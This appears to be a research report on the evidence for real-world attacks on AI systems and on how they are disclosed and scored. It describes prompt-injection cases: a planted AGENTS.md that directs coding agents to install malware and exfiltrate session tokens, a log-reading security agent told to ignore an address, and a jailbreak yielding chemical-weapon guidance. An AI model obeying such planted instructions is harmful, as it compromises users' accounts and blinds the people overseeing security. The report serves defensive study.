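Forever Security, the firm that tested coding tools with a rigged project, found a clearer example of an attack on an AI-specific weakness. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the firm discovered a file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents look for files with this name and treat the contents as standing instructions. This one resembled engineering notes but contained instructions to install a malicious package and send out session tokens, which can give a thief access to a user's accounts.

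The attacker needed little new skill. The malicious package was about two years old and came from an earlier campaign, so the attacker only had to write the instructions for an AI agent. Access was harder because, although websites can place some kinds of file in the Downloads folder without the user's consent, the user still has to run an agent there. Forever couldn't determine how the file had arrived and assumed that it came from a compromised website. The tokens are valuable enough to explain the motive. One file on one computer doesn't show how many others the attacker planted.

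Research on prompt injection was published years before this attack, but the report doesn't say whether anyone had described this particular route. It is also unclear whether the customer's agent had begun to follow the attacker's instructions. Forever says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage, and that its researchers later made the same method work on Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The account comes from a single company that sells security, so it is weaker evidence than CISA's confirmation of the Langflow attacks.

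If the account is right, at least one attacker already had the method when Forever published it. Forever treats the agents' behaviour as a matter of design that vendors cannot patch. An attack like this could therefore happen many times without producing a CVE number or an entry in CISA's catalogue.

A more striking story has even less evidence to support it. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a French technical director at the security company Check Point describes a business that used AI agents to read its security logs. Attackers wrote an instruction in a free-text field of their web requests, telling the agent to ignore a certain address for ten minutes. The agent followed the instruction, and a later message told it to resume. The account doesn't explain how the attackers knew or guessed that an AI agent was reading the logs, and it doesn't name the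 victim or give a date. If the story is true, the attack also removed some of the records that could have proved it.

Other evidence concerns preparation for attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection. Between July and October 2026, the security company Ox Security examined 542,207 pieces of open-source software, including MCP servers, which give AI agents access to tools and data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* says prompt injection or similar manipulation appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious. This figure covers only the suspicious servers, and the article doesn't say how many agents connected to them.

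### An attacker who delegated the search

Attackers can also use AI agents to choose among published flaws. In 2026 Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a DeepSeek model to attack devices on the internet. The agent first tried the Langflow flaw from March, but the target's settings blocked the attempt. It then looked up other published flaws by itself, including some in n8n, another program for building AI workflows. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) reports that the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly with the agent and partly by hand.

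Here the attacker didn't need to know of any particular flaw in advance, because the agent could find one that suited the target. The agent also reduced the work each attempt took. Unit 42 says it did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. Any detailed advisory could help an attacker like this, even one about a product the attacker has never heard of.

The report gives the number of targets but not the number of successful break-ins, so it can't show how much the agent improved the attacker's results. It also lists the exploitation of a flaw in Apache Tomcat, a web server, under both the autonomous campaign and the attacker's manual operations, so readers can't tell what AI added.

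### EchoLeak, a severe flaw without a known victim

EchoLeak and the Langflow flaw of March 2026 both had a CVSS score of 9.3. Attackers were exploiting the Langflow flaw within a day of its publication. Microsoft says nobody exploited EchoLeak, and its statement is still the only evidence of that. Pustozerova and colleagues list EchoLeak among the vulnerabilities of AI agents but mention no attack that used it.

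EchoLeak was at least as attractive to attackers as Langflow in terms of access and motive, since one email could extract a company's data. The main difference was that Microsoft had fixed its own service before the details were published, so attackers who first learned of the flaw from them could no longer use that route. Langflow's users each had to install an update, and those who hadn't done so within a day were exposed.

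Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind. It affected a real product, but in Raff and colleagues' list it would belong with the weaknesses that an outsider disclosed and no attacker is known to have used. A database with a single column for "real-world incidents" would record EchoLeak and the planted AGENTS.md file in the same way.

### What a report should record

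Better records could answer some of the questions that these cases leave open. Pustozerova and colleagues propose a list of things to record when someone attacks an AI agent, drawing on 23 experts from companies and universities. They start from the premise that an agent's failure unfolds over many steps, whereas an ordinary model may fail on a single input. For example, an agent may read an instruction on Monday, store it in memory and act on it on Friday. The table groups the main fields on their list.

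| Subject | What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and data | Everything the agent read and wrote, with the origin or version of outside data | Whether the instruction came from an email, a web page or an earlier session |
| Traces | Messages between agent and user, and the text of the agent's reasoning | When the agent began to follow the attacker |
| Autonomy | What the design let the agent do alone, and what it actually did alone | Whether a person approved the harmful step |
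| Tool use | The tools available, the ones used, their inputs and responses, and any effects on the operating system | Whether the agent ran the attacker's program |
| Identity and delegation | Whose permissions the agent used, and who or what started the task | Whether the attacker borrowed a legitimate user's access |
| Other agents | The planned and actual arrangement of agents, and the messages among them | Which agent passed the instruction on |

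A record of tool use would show whether the customer's agent had followed the instructions in the planted AGENTS.md file. It might not show how the file arrived, because the browser had probably put it there before the agent started. The list of fields is a preliminary proposal based on expert opinion, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which fields should be mandatory.

They also say that security reports need more information about the attacker than safety reports do. A safety report describes harm that an AI system caused, perhaps through a simple malfunction, whereas in a security incident somebody chose the target and the method. Yet almost all the proposed fields describe the agent. They would help establish how the attacker reached the system, and the messages might show repeated attempts, but no field records the attacker's skill or aims, or whether the attack copied something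 already public.

That last item would be especially useful for disclosure decisions, and an investigator could often supply it by comparing the malicious text with published examples. A close match would suggest copying, but different wording would prove less because an attacker can easily rephrase a published prompt. The number of failed attempts before the first success would also help, because it indicates how much effort the attack took.

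Detailed records also create risks. They can contain personal data and trade secrets, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company just to force a revealing report. An attacker who knows what investigators record might also design an attack that leaves no trace in those fields. One remedy Pustozerova and colleagues suggest is replacing written accounts with broad categories that many incidents share. This protects the victim, but a category such as "prompt injection by email" would not show whether criminals had copied a published attack. A fuller report for a small group of investigators could preserve that detail, and Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for different readers.

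Aviation has been cited as evidence that mandatory reporting can work. European rules require certain aviation events to be reported, with identifying details removed and protections against punishment for the people who report them.

### Reporting duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act contains several reporting duties. Article 73, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. But the Digital Omnibus, a later set of amendments, has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

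Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they should do this. A company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model also reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

The postponed requirements include rules on keeping logs, so the law may for a time require a company to report an incident without requiring the logs that would explain it. Once those rules apply, they will require companies to keep logs for only six months. Pustozerova and colleagues worry that this is too short for an attack that someone prepares gradually. In Bilge and Dumitras's data on ordinary software, attackers had used secret flaws for an average of 312 days before the public learned of them,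 which is longer than the minimum logs would cover.

Article 73 also applies only when there is harm, so discovering that an attacker got into a system, or could have, is not enough to trigger it. Pustozerova and colleagues note that vulnerabilities such as EchoLeak fall outside the reporting duty unless they lead to harm of the kind the Act defines. A company that noticed the first attempts at a new attack and stopped them all would have nothing to report under Article 73, although a researcher deciding whether to publish the same attack would want to know about them.

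## Surveys, interviews and vendors' disclosure policies

Companies know of some attacks that never reach a public database, and researchers have tried to learn about them by asking the people who build and run AI systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners shortly before ChatGPT came out. They recruited first from their own contacts, then by sending direct messages to members of online communities for machine learning practitioners. Participants were anonymous and unpaid. One community was for users of a toolkit for testing models against attacks, which may help explain why 29% of participants claimed some knowledge of the subject.

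The researchers asked the 139 survey participants whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of an AI-based workflow, product or system. Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had, and the researchers asked them to describe it.

| What they described | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 | 3.6% |
| A data breach, perhaps unrelated to machine learning | 6 | 4.3% |
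| An ordinary attack, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 | 2.9% |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 | 6.5% |

Even the five attacks on machine learning are doubtful. Two were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. A third participant wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other two attacks would not have required reading a research paper. Job seekers had spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances, and workers who feared that automation would replace them had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

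### Why the reported rate could be too low or too high

Suppose a share p of companies have suffered an attack and a share s of those noticed it. A share f of the other companies mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. The share that reports an attack is then

ps + (1 − p)f.

If 20% of companies have suffered an attack, 15% of those noticed it, and 1% of the others wrongly believe they were attacked, 3.8% will report an attack in a survey. The figure will also be 3.8% if only 1% have suffered an attack, 80% of those noticed it, and 3% of the others are mistaken. The same survey result can therefore come from true rates that differ by a factor of twenty.

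Some evidence suggests that s was low. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that most were not equipped to detect or respond to attacks on their models. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, cites a study in which 24% of practitioners had never heard of any of four common types of attack, and so would be unlikely to recognise one.

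Mistakes in the other direction also happen. In interviews for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021), practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with unrelated threats. Two replies to the 2022 survey show how much depends on the person answering. One participant said a common family of malware had made a model worse, which resembled data poisoning, but explained that the cause was a badly configured filter. A less careful participant might have reported an attack. Another said users were testing comments on the company's spam and abuse filters and sharing what they learned. The participant mentioned this deliberate attempt at evasion when answering a question about a different kind of attack, so a survey with only one question about past attacks might have missed it.

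People who have experienced an attack may also be more willing to answer a survey about attacks. If 2% of practitioners knew of one and were three times as likely to respond as others, they would make up almost 6% of the responses. Nine people told Grosse and colleagues they had declined after looking at the questionnaire because they lacked knowledge or exposure, or thought the topic irrelevant to their work. Counting all nine as "no" would lower the 17.3% only to 16.2%, but people who ignored the invitation gave no reason, and there may have been many more of them. Confidentiality can bias the result the other way, and one person declined for that reason.

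Participants who reported a circumvention tended to report more defences. Grosse and colleagues take this to mean that the number of defences depends partly on exposure to threats. But companies with more defences may notice more attacks, and a survey done at one time can't show which came first.

### What outsiders can reach

Practitioners can probably describe how their systems are set up more reliably than they can recognise an attack. The survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) therefore provides firmer evidence on access, one of the five questions about an attacker. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, they surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities. They excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

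About 33% of participants let outsiders send queries to their model and see its outputs, while 25% gave outsiders no access at all. The model was publicly available in 8% of cases, and the training data in 7%. Evasion attacks that require having the model were possible against 4% of the systems, compared with 35% for those that require only sending inputs and seeing outputs.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and 19% of participants didn't answer. The table compares the answers given with the number of queries that published attacks needed, according to two earlier reviews.

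| Queries | Evasion papers that needed this many | Model-extraction papers that needed this many | Participants who allowed this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 37% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 5% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 10 | 1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 16% |

Most of the evasion attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few participants set a limit in that range. Most companies allowed either very few queries or an unlimited number. Judged on query limits alone, an attack that needs 1,000 queries could work against about 24% of these systems, while one that needs only a handful could work against up to 44%. A paper that shows how to carry out a known attack with fewer queries could therefore expose systems that their query limits had protected.

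Participants could describe only the routes they knew about. Almost half adapted models that others had trained, so an attacker could have tampered with such a model before the company received it. Participants also answered before AI assistants commonly read email and web pages. Even if outsiders can't query a company's assistant, the assistant may still read a message from one, which was all that EchoLeak required.

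Grosse and colleagues put the survey's margin of error at about 6 percentage points. This would be right for a random sample, but their participants were volunteers, mostly in Europe and North America. They also asked participants how likely they would be to notice an attack, which could have helped to estimate s. The answers, on a scale of 1 to 100, were spread widely around 50, as guesses might be, and the researchers judged them unusable.

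### From 32 incidents to 54% of companies

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) built a database of 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and newly collected ones. They built it because published accounts usually leave out details of the company and its application, which makes it hard to work out what the attacker wanted. Many of the incidents happened because companies hadn't followed established security and privacy practices. The database can help explain why attacks succeed, but it can't show how common they are, because nobody knows how many companies could have contributed an incident.

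In a more recent survey, which the security company Check Point reported in May 2026, 54% of respondents said they had experienced an AI-related security incident, according to IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’*. Check Point counted employees' unauthorised use of AI tools (41%), attacks that used AI-generated content such as deepfakes (37%), and leaks of sensitive data to or through AI services (32%). Only the leaks could include attacks on an AI system, and many of them may be employees pasting confidential text into a chatbot. The difference between the two surveys therefore doesn't mean that attacks on AI have risen from 3.6% to 54%.

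The two surveys could differ this much because people use the word "incident" for different things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It adopts a broad definition that covers events that caused harm or could have, but does not specify whether anyone intended the harm.

In Check Point's survey, 24% of respondents couldn't confirm whether they had experienced an incident because they lacked visibility. Adding the 54% leaves at most 22% who could say they hadn't. The 24% may be the survey's most useful figure because it shows that many companies can't give a reliable answer, however carefully the questions are worded.

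### Which reports vendors accept

Outside researchers also find weaknesses, and vendors' policies help determine what happens to their reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the public policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from the market-research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 vendors (36%). About 40% ran a *bug bounty*, which pays for valid reports. Most of the others accepted reports without paying or gave only a contact address.

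Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned weaknesses specific to AI in their policies, and only seven explicitly refused all reports about AI. Vendors that didn't mention these weaknesses might still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code, but its policy didn't mention AI weaknesses, so a researcher reading it couldn't have known whether the company would accept such a report.

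The next table shows how often policies accepted or excluded certain types of report. The numbers are small because most policies mention few types.

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

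Vendors usually accept a report if it shows a familiar kind of harm, such as access to someone else's data, however the attacker caused it. They also want reports of model extraction, which threatens their own intellectual property. They are least willing to accept reports that a model produces something it shouldn't. The most common reasons vendors gave for an exclusion were that the report showed no clear security impact and that the model was behaving as expected.

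Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 entries in the AI Incident Database that involved these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the entries, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports on such issues. Both the policies and papers at leading security conferences concentrated on technical attacks such as evasion and model extraction. Vendors and researchers may be neglecting the problems that do most harm, but the database relies heavily on news coverage, as Piao and colleagues acknowledge. Journalists can see a chatbot's offensive reply much more easily than a stolen model.

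Vendors also changed their policies late. Researchers published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. By August 2025 many more vendors had added rules on AI. Vendors may have accepted such reports earlier under general rules, so the dates show when researchers could be sure of the policy rather than when vendors began to fix these weaknesses.

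It can also be unclear whom to tell about a problem. Many products run on another company's model, and a researcher may not know which one. If the report goes to the product's maker, that company may be unable to change the model, and the model's developer may not hear of the problem unless someone forwards the report.

### The dispute over jailbreak reports

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that people who find dangerous jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests developers' models, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, so they know the process well, but they are also campaigning to change it. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude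 jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google lets users flag a bad answer within its product, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no way to tell Google what method had produced it. Flagging one answer is of limited use if the same method works on thousands of other requests.

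Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. OpenAI has argued that bug bounties are poorly suited to problems with a model's behaviour because it can't fix them directly, the way it can fix a separate software bug. Google's point about sessions is convincing when the only result is a rude reply, but much weaker when the answer helps the user harm other people. Vendors have good reason not to promise a complete fix, since one is difficult, but they could still use a report to block the jailbreak it describes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

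OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into the programs and sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's express consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, findings and communications.

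The main reason for these terms is safety. A criminal could use a published jailbreak before the vendor blocked it, and a full report may contain dangerous instructions as well as the prompt that produced them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They object that the terms have no end date and cover much more than those prompts and answers, and so protect developers' reputations better than they protect the public.

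The case for secrecy is weaker once the vendor has blocked a jailbreak, but the jailbreak may still work on other companies' models. That risk justifies keeping its exact text from the public, but equally justifies telling the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell those companies.

Anthropic has adopted more open terms for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected vendors. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this channel because of pressure after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model, not because cyber jailbreaks carry less risk. The terms could also differ partly because publishing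 weapons instructions is more dangerous.

Confidentiality also affects what outsiders can learn about attackers. Researchers could use a repaired, unpublished jailbreak to test how much detail novices need, but a participant in Anthropic's weapons programme would need permission to supply one. Public jailbreaks come disproportionately from people who refused the terms or never applied, and these people may differ in skill and method from those who signed.

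### Reasons not to look or tell

Researchers who report a jailbreak may face legal risk, because testing a model for harmful answers can break its terms of use. Some vendors offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules of a disclosure programme. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI weaknesses but only 18% of the others. A safe harbour may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak that the programme excludes.

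Vendors also have something to lose, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a successful universal jailbreak undermines that claim. They grade the severity of reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Gleave's organisation has found that vendors listen but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for repairs. Such disputes don't show that a vendor is wrong, since researchers also gain when their findings are rated as serious. Outsiders can't judge who is right without published criteria.

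A written record of a known risk could help someone sue a developer for negligence. Legal scholars have warned that this discourages developers from documenting risks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that it may explain why some reports go unanswered. They have no direct evidence of this, and an understaffed safety team would also leave emails unanswered. Ignoring a report might not help in court anyway, since the email would still show that the company was warned. The incentive not to look for attacks is probably stronger, because a company that doesn't check its logs for a particular attack creates no record of what it would have found.

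Responsibility within a company can also be unclear. In *Position: Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) report that people assume security is another team's job, and that companies haven't settled when the AI team or the security team should act. Even a company that wants to share an incident may be unable to reproduce it without revealing its model or training data. The paper suggests demonstrating the same cause on a public model with other data. This protects the company's property, but it works only if investigators have identified the cause correctly, which can be difficult or impossible for AI systems.

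### What shared reporting would reveal about attackers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them by common criteria, alert every affected developer and let researchers publish after a limited embargo. The clearinghouse would resemble the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports on AI into that centre's process. The tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

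The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks it received, how severe they were and how long each developer took to fix them. The repair times would help someone decide how long to delay publication. Duplicate reports could show how often separate researchers find the same jailbreak, if the staff could agree on when two differently worded prompts count as the same. But all of these figures would cover only jailbreaks that people chose to report. A criminal with a working jailbreak has no reason to submit it, so the clearinghouse couldn't measure how many attackers already had one.

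Developers could supply some of that information from their own monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information on jailbreaks. If members share prompts from real misuse, they could check whether criminals copy published jailbreaks or write their own. Outsiders would learn this only if the companies published the results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to disclose at least how much they use the agreement.

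Bieringer and colleagues argue that reports on AI security should concentrate on which weaknesses attackers exploit, because everyone already knows that nearly all models have some. They point out that the OECD's widely used template for AI incident reports has 29 fields but none about the attacker or the attacker's capability. They also propose *disclosure datasets*, in which organisations collect harmful inputs and release them together. Many AI weaknesses have no patch, but holding the inputs back for a joint release would give vendors time to limit access or strengthen other defences before anyone else saw them.

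Such a dataset could show which methods attackers use, but a list of prompts doesn't show how many attempts failed or whether a prompt came from a criminal, a researcher or a curious customer. To tell these people apart, a company would have to link each prompt to the account's earlier activity and to what happened afterwards, which raises the same privacy problems as detailed incident records. The batches would also arrive too late for some decisions. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in March can't wait for September's dataset to learn whether criminals were already using it.

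## How the gaps affect disclosure, scoring and repair decisions

People often have to decide how to handle AI weaknesses before they have good evidence about attackers. A vendor must judge how urgent a report is, and a researcher must choose how much to publish. A company that uses the product may have to accept a repair that makes the product work less well. Not knowing what attackers can do matters much more for some of these decisions than for others.

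### Scoring a weakness that could be anywhere

Security teams receive more reports than they can handle at once, so they score vulnerabilities to help decide which to fix first. CVSS, the usual scale, measures technical severity and isn't meant to set priorities on its own, though many organisations give it a lot of weight. Scorers should consider the "reasonable worst case".

Spring and colleagues tried to score a very general weakness on each of the eight base metrics of CVSS version 3.1. The weakness is that an attacker can craft inputs that fool classifiers trained by gradient descent.

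| Metric | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | In some systems, an attacker can cause the mistake remotely |
| Attack complexity | Low | An attacker can automate the attack |
| Privileges required | None | An attacker may be able to submit inputs without logging in |
| User interaction | None | The victim doesn't have to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | Fooling the model changes how the car or robot around it behaves |
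| Confidentiality | None | They ignored any loss of secret data |
| Integrity | High | The model gives a wrong answer |
| Availability | High | A car that changes lanes by mistake could crash |

These choices give the maximum score of 10.0. Each is plausible, but together they describe one especially dangerous use. In an app that sorts holiday photos, the same weakness might cause nothing worse than a wrong label. If the first four choices stay the same, the CVSS formula then gives 5.3. If the attack is also difficult and the user has to open a doctored picture, the score falls to 3.1.

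People know roughly what an ordinary product is for. A flaw in a payroll program might expose everyone's salary, but it won't cause a car crash. Gradient descent isn't tied to a particular use, so whatever bad outcome someone imagines, there may be a worse one in another system. There is no clear point where the worst case stops being reasonable. Spring and colleagues couldn't tell whether a score of 10.0 meant that the weakness was exceptionally serious or that CVSS was the wrong tool. They suspected the latter, partly because people had made similar complaints about using CVSS for medical devices and industrial control systems.

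Scoring a particular trained model helps only a little. Spring and colleagues considered a T-shirt pattern that stops two popular object detectors from detecting the person wearing it. Anyone can download these detectors and build them into a shop's visitor counter or a vehicle, so the worst case is still very bad. Spring and colleagues expected most weaknesses in trained models to score above 9.0, which counts as critical. There might be several hundred such entries a year, compared with the 20,000 CVE numbers assigned in 2019. A security team could handle that many, but the scores wouldn't help it choose among the entries.

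Attacks on language models also tend to get similar scores. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) applied CVSS and three other established schemes to 56 attacks and found that scores varied little between types such as jailbreaks, prompt injection and model extraction. Three language models made the assessments and people checked them, so some of the similarity may come from the scorers.

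Much of the missing information is about how the system is used, and the company that runs it can supply that. It is harder to find out whether anyone is attacking the system.

### Scoring by observed exploitation

Spring and colleagues recommend an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC, which Spring had helped to design at the Software Engineering Institute of Carnegie Mellon University. SSVC produces a decision instead of a number. In the version that CISA (2022) uses, an analyst records four things about a vulnerability:

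- whether attackers have exploited it, or a public proof of concept exists, or neither
- whether an attacker could reliably automate the attack
- whether the attack gives partial or total control of the affected software, or of the information on it
- how much the affected system matters to the organisation's mission and to public well-being

The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means repairing the flaw during normal updates, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means repairing it sooner than usual, and "Act" means repairing it as soon as possible, with the organisation's leaders involved. CISA's guide lists all 36 combinations of answers, 12 for each state of exploitation. The table shows how many combinations lead to each decision.

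| Evidence of exploitation | Track | Track* | Attend | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Public proof of concept | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Active exploitation | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

A vulnerability can't be rated "Act" without credible evidence that attackers have used it. If a vulnerability has a public proof of concept, evidence of a real attack changes the decision in nine of the 12 combinations. This evidence therefore has a large effect on the result, and it is the hardest kind to get for AI systems.

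SSVC handles the general misclassification weakness better than CVSS does. CERT/CC's *Gathering Information About Exploitation* counts a "well-known method of exploitation" as a public proof of concept, and this weakness has such a method. If an attacker can automate the attack, the decision is "Track" for the photo app, where little is at stake, and "Attend" for a fleet of self-driving cars. One credible report of a real attack on the cars would raise the decision to "Act".

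By the same definition, nearly every prompt injection already has a public proof of concept, because the general method is well known. Publishing a new route into an assistant may therefore not change the SSVC rating, even if that route was the only thing many attackers were missing.

SSVC also has no value for "unknown". CISA chooses the value that seems most reasonable from past events, and acknowledges that this requires reliable historical evidence. CISA has that evidence for ordinary software, including its own catalogue of exploited flaws. But an attack on an AI assistant may leave no trace outside the vendor's records, so analysts will tend to choose the same value whether or not attackers are exploiting the weakness. AI weaknesses can then rank below software bugs only because fewer people can notice the attacks.

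A security team can partly correct for this by working out the decision twice, once assuming attackers are exploiting the weakness and once assuming they aren't. If fooling the photo app takes work tailored to each user, so that an attacker can't automate it, the decision is "Track" either way and the team needn't investigate further. For the cars, assuming exploitation changes the decision from "Attend" to "Act", so searching the logs for signs of an attack is worth the effort.

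The entry for technical impact can also depend on how many attempts the attacker can make. CISA counts an attack that only occasionally gives total control as "partial" if the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts. An injection that gives total control 1% of the time would be partial if the vendor blocks accounts after ten attempts, and might be total if there is no limit.

### A scoring system for AI agents

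In March 2026 OWASP released version 0.8 of AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents, as Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, reported. It starts from a CVSS score and adds points for features that could make an attack on an agent worse. There are ten of these, including acting without human approval, access to powerful tools, and memory that lasts between sessions. Each counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. If C is the CVSS score and F is the total for the ten features, the AIVSS score is

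(C + (10 − C) × (F / 10) × T) × M.

T depends on whether anyone has exploited the weakness, and M depends on how well existing mitigations work. The agent's features thus raise the score part of the way from the CVSS score to 10.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, but the features add up to 6.5. OWASP assumes that a proof of concept exists and no mitigation works, which gives a score of 7.1. The next table shows how the score would change with different evidence about exploitation.

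| Evidence | T | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have used the weakness | 1.00 | 7.2 | High |
| A proof of concept exists | 0.97 | 7.1 | High |
| No known exploit | 0.50 | 4.7 | Medium |

In OWASP's scoring, a confirmed attack raises the score only 0.1 points above the score for a proof of concept, and the difference could never exceed 0.3 for any weakness. OWASP argues that the difference should be small because exploits for agents are often plain text that needs no further programming, and because attackers can use AI to turn a description into an attack. In SSVC, by contrast, confirmation of an attack can move a weakness into the most urgent category.

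That is a reasonable argument about how easy an attack is, but it doesn't show that attacks happen. EchoLeak was an easy way to steal data, yet it still has no known victims. Google's search of the web likewise found no significant use of the data-stealing prompts that researchers had published. AIVSS avoids the problem of missing records by treating a proof of concept almost like an attack, but a team that uses it can't rank a weakness that criminals exploit every day much higher than one that only researchers have tried.

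AIVSS scores also bunch together near the top. OWASP works through ten examples, one for each of its core risks. CVSS rates three of them critical, three high, three medium and one low, whereas AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. OWASP advises treating scores within the same band as equal, so the seven critical examples are tied. The examples may be more severe than typical findings, and they all assume weak or missing mitigations.

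Even a strong mitigation reduces an AIVSS score by only a third. OWASP calls this limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. It is also preparing an SSVC-style decision tree for agents, whose users would again have to decide what to enter when nobody knows whether attacks are happening.

### The case for publishing more exploits

How severe a weakness is doesn't settle how much a researcher should publish about it. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, argued that software disclosure rules need changing because AI weaknesses tend to differ from software bugs in four ways:

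- **Patches are harder to make.** In a contest to protect image classifiers against subtle noise, the winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered images still fooled it more than half the time.
- **Many systems stay vulnerable.** A vendor may know of a weakness but find the fix too expensive or too damaging to performance. OpenAI left a bug affecting its GPT-3 model alone because it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining at an estimated $4.6 million. A fix can also create a new weakness. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may make it easier for them to make a tank appear where there is none.
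- **A weakness may affect only one user.** Face recognition on a phone can adapt to its owner, so an image that fools one phone may not fool another. Security teams then can't identify the vulnerable phones by checking which software version they run.
- **Proofs of concept are less useful to attackers.** They are often unreliable, and researchers tend to assume the access that a real attacker would have to obtain.

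Lohn and Hoffman's two main conclusions about disclosure were that researchers should inform users as well as vendors, because users increasingly have to protect themselves, and that researchers should publish more proofs of concept. A security team may need a proof of concept to find out whether its version of a system is vulnerable. Lohn and Hoffman thought publishing one was less risky for AI systems than for ordinary software because attacks on AI systems were brittle.

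### Whether the attacks are still brittle

One of Lohn and Hoffman's examples is a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from an image-recognition system. The pattern has to work from every angle, because a single frame that reveals the launcher can ruin the deception. If the pattern has a 99% chance of working in each frame, independently of the others, the launcher has only about a 5% chance of staying hidden for 300 frames.

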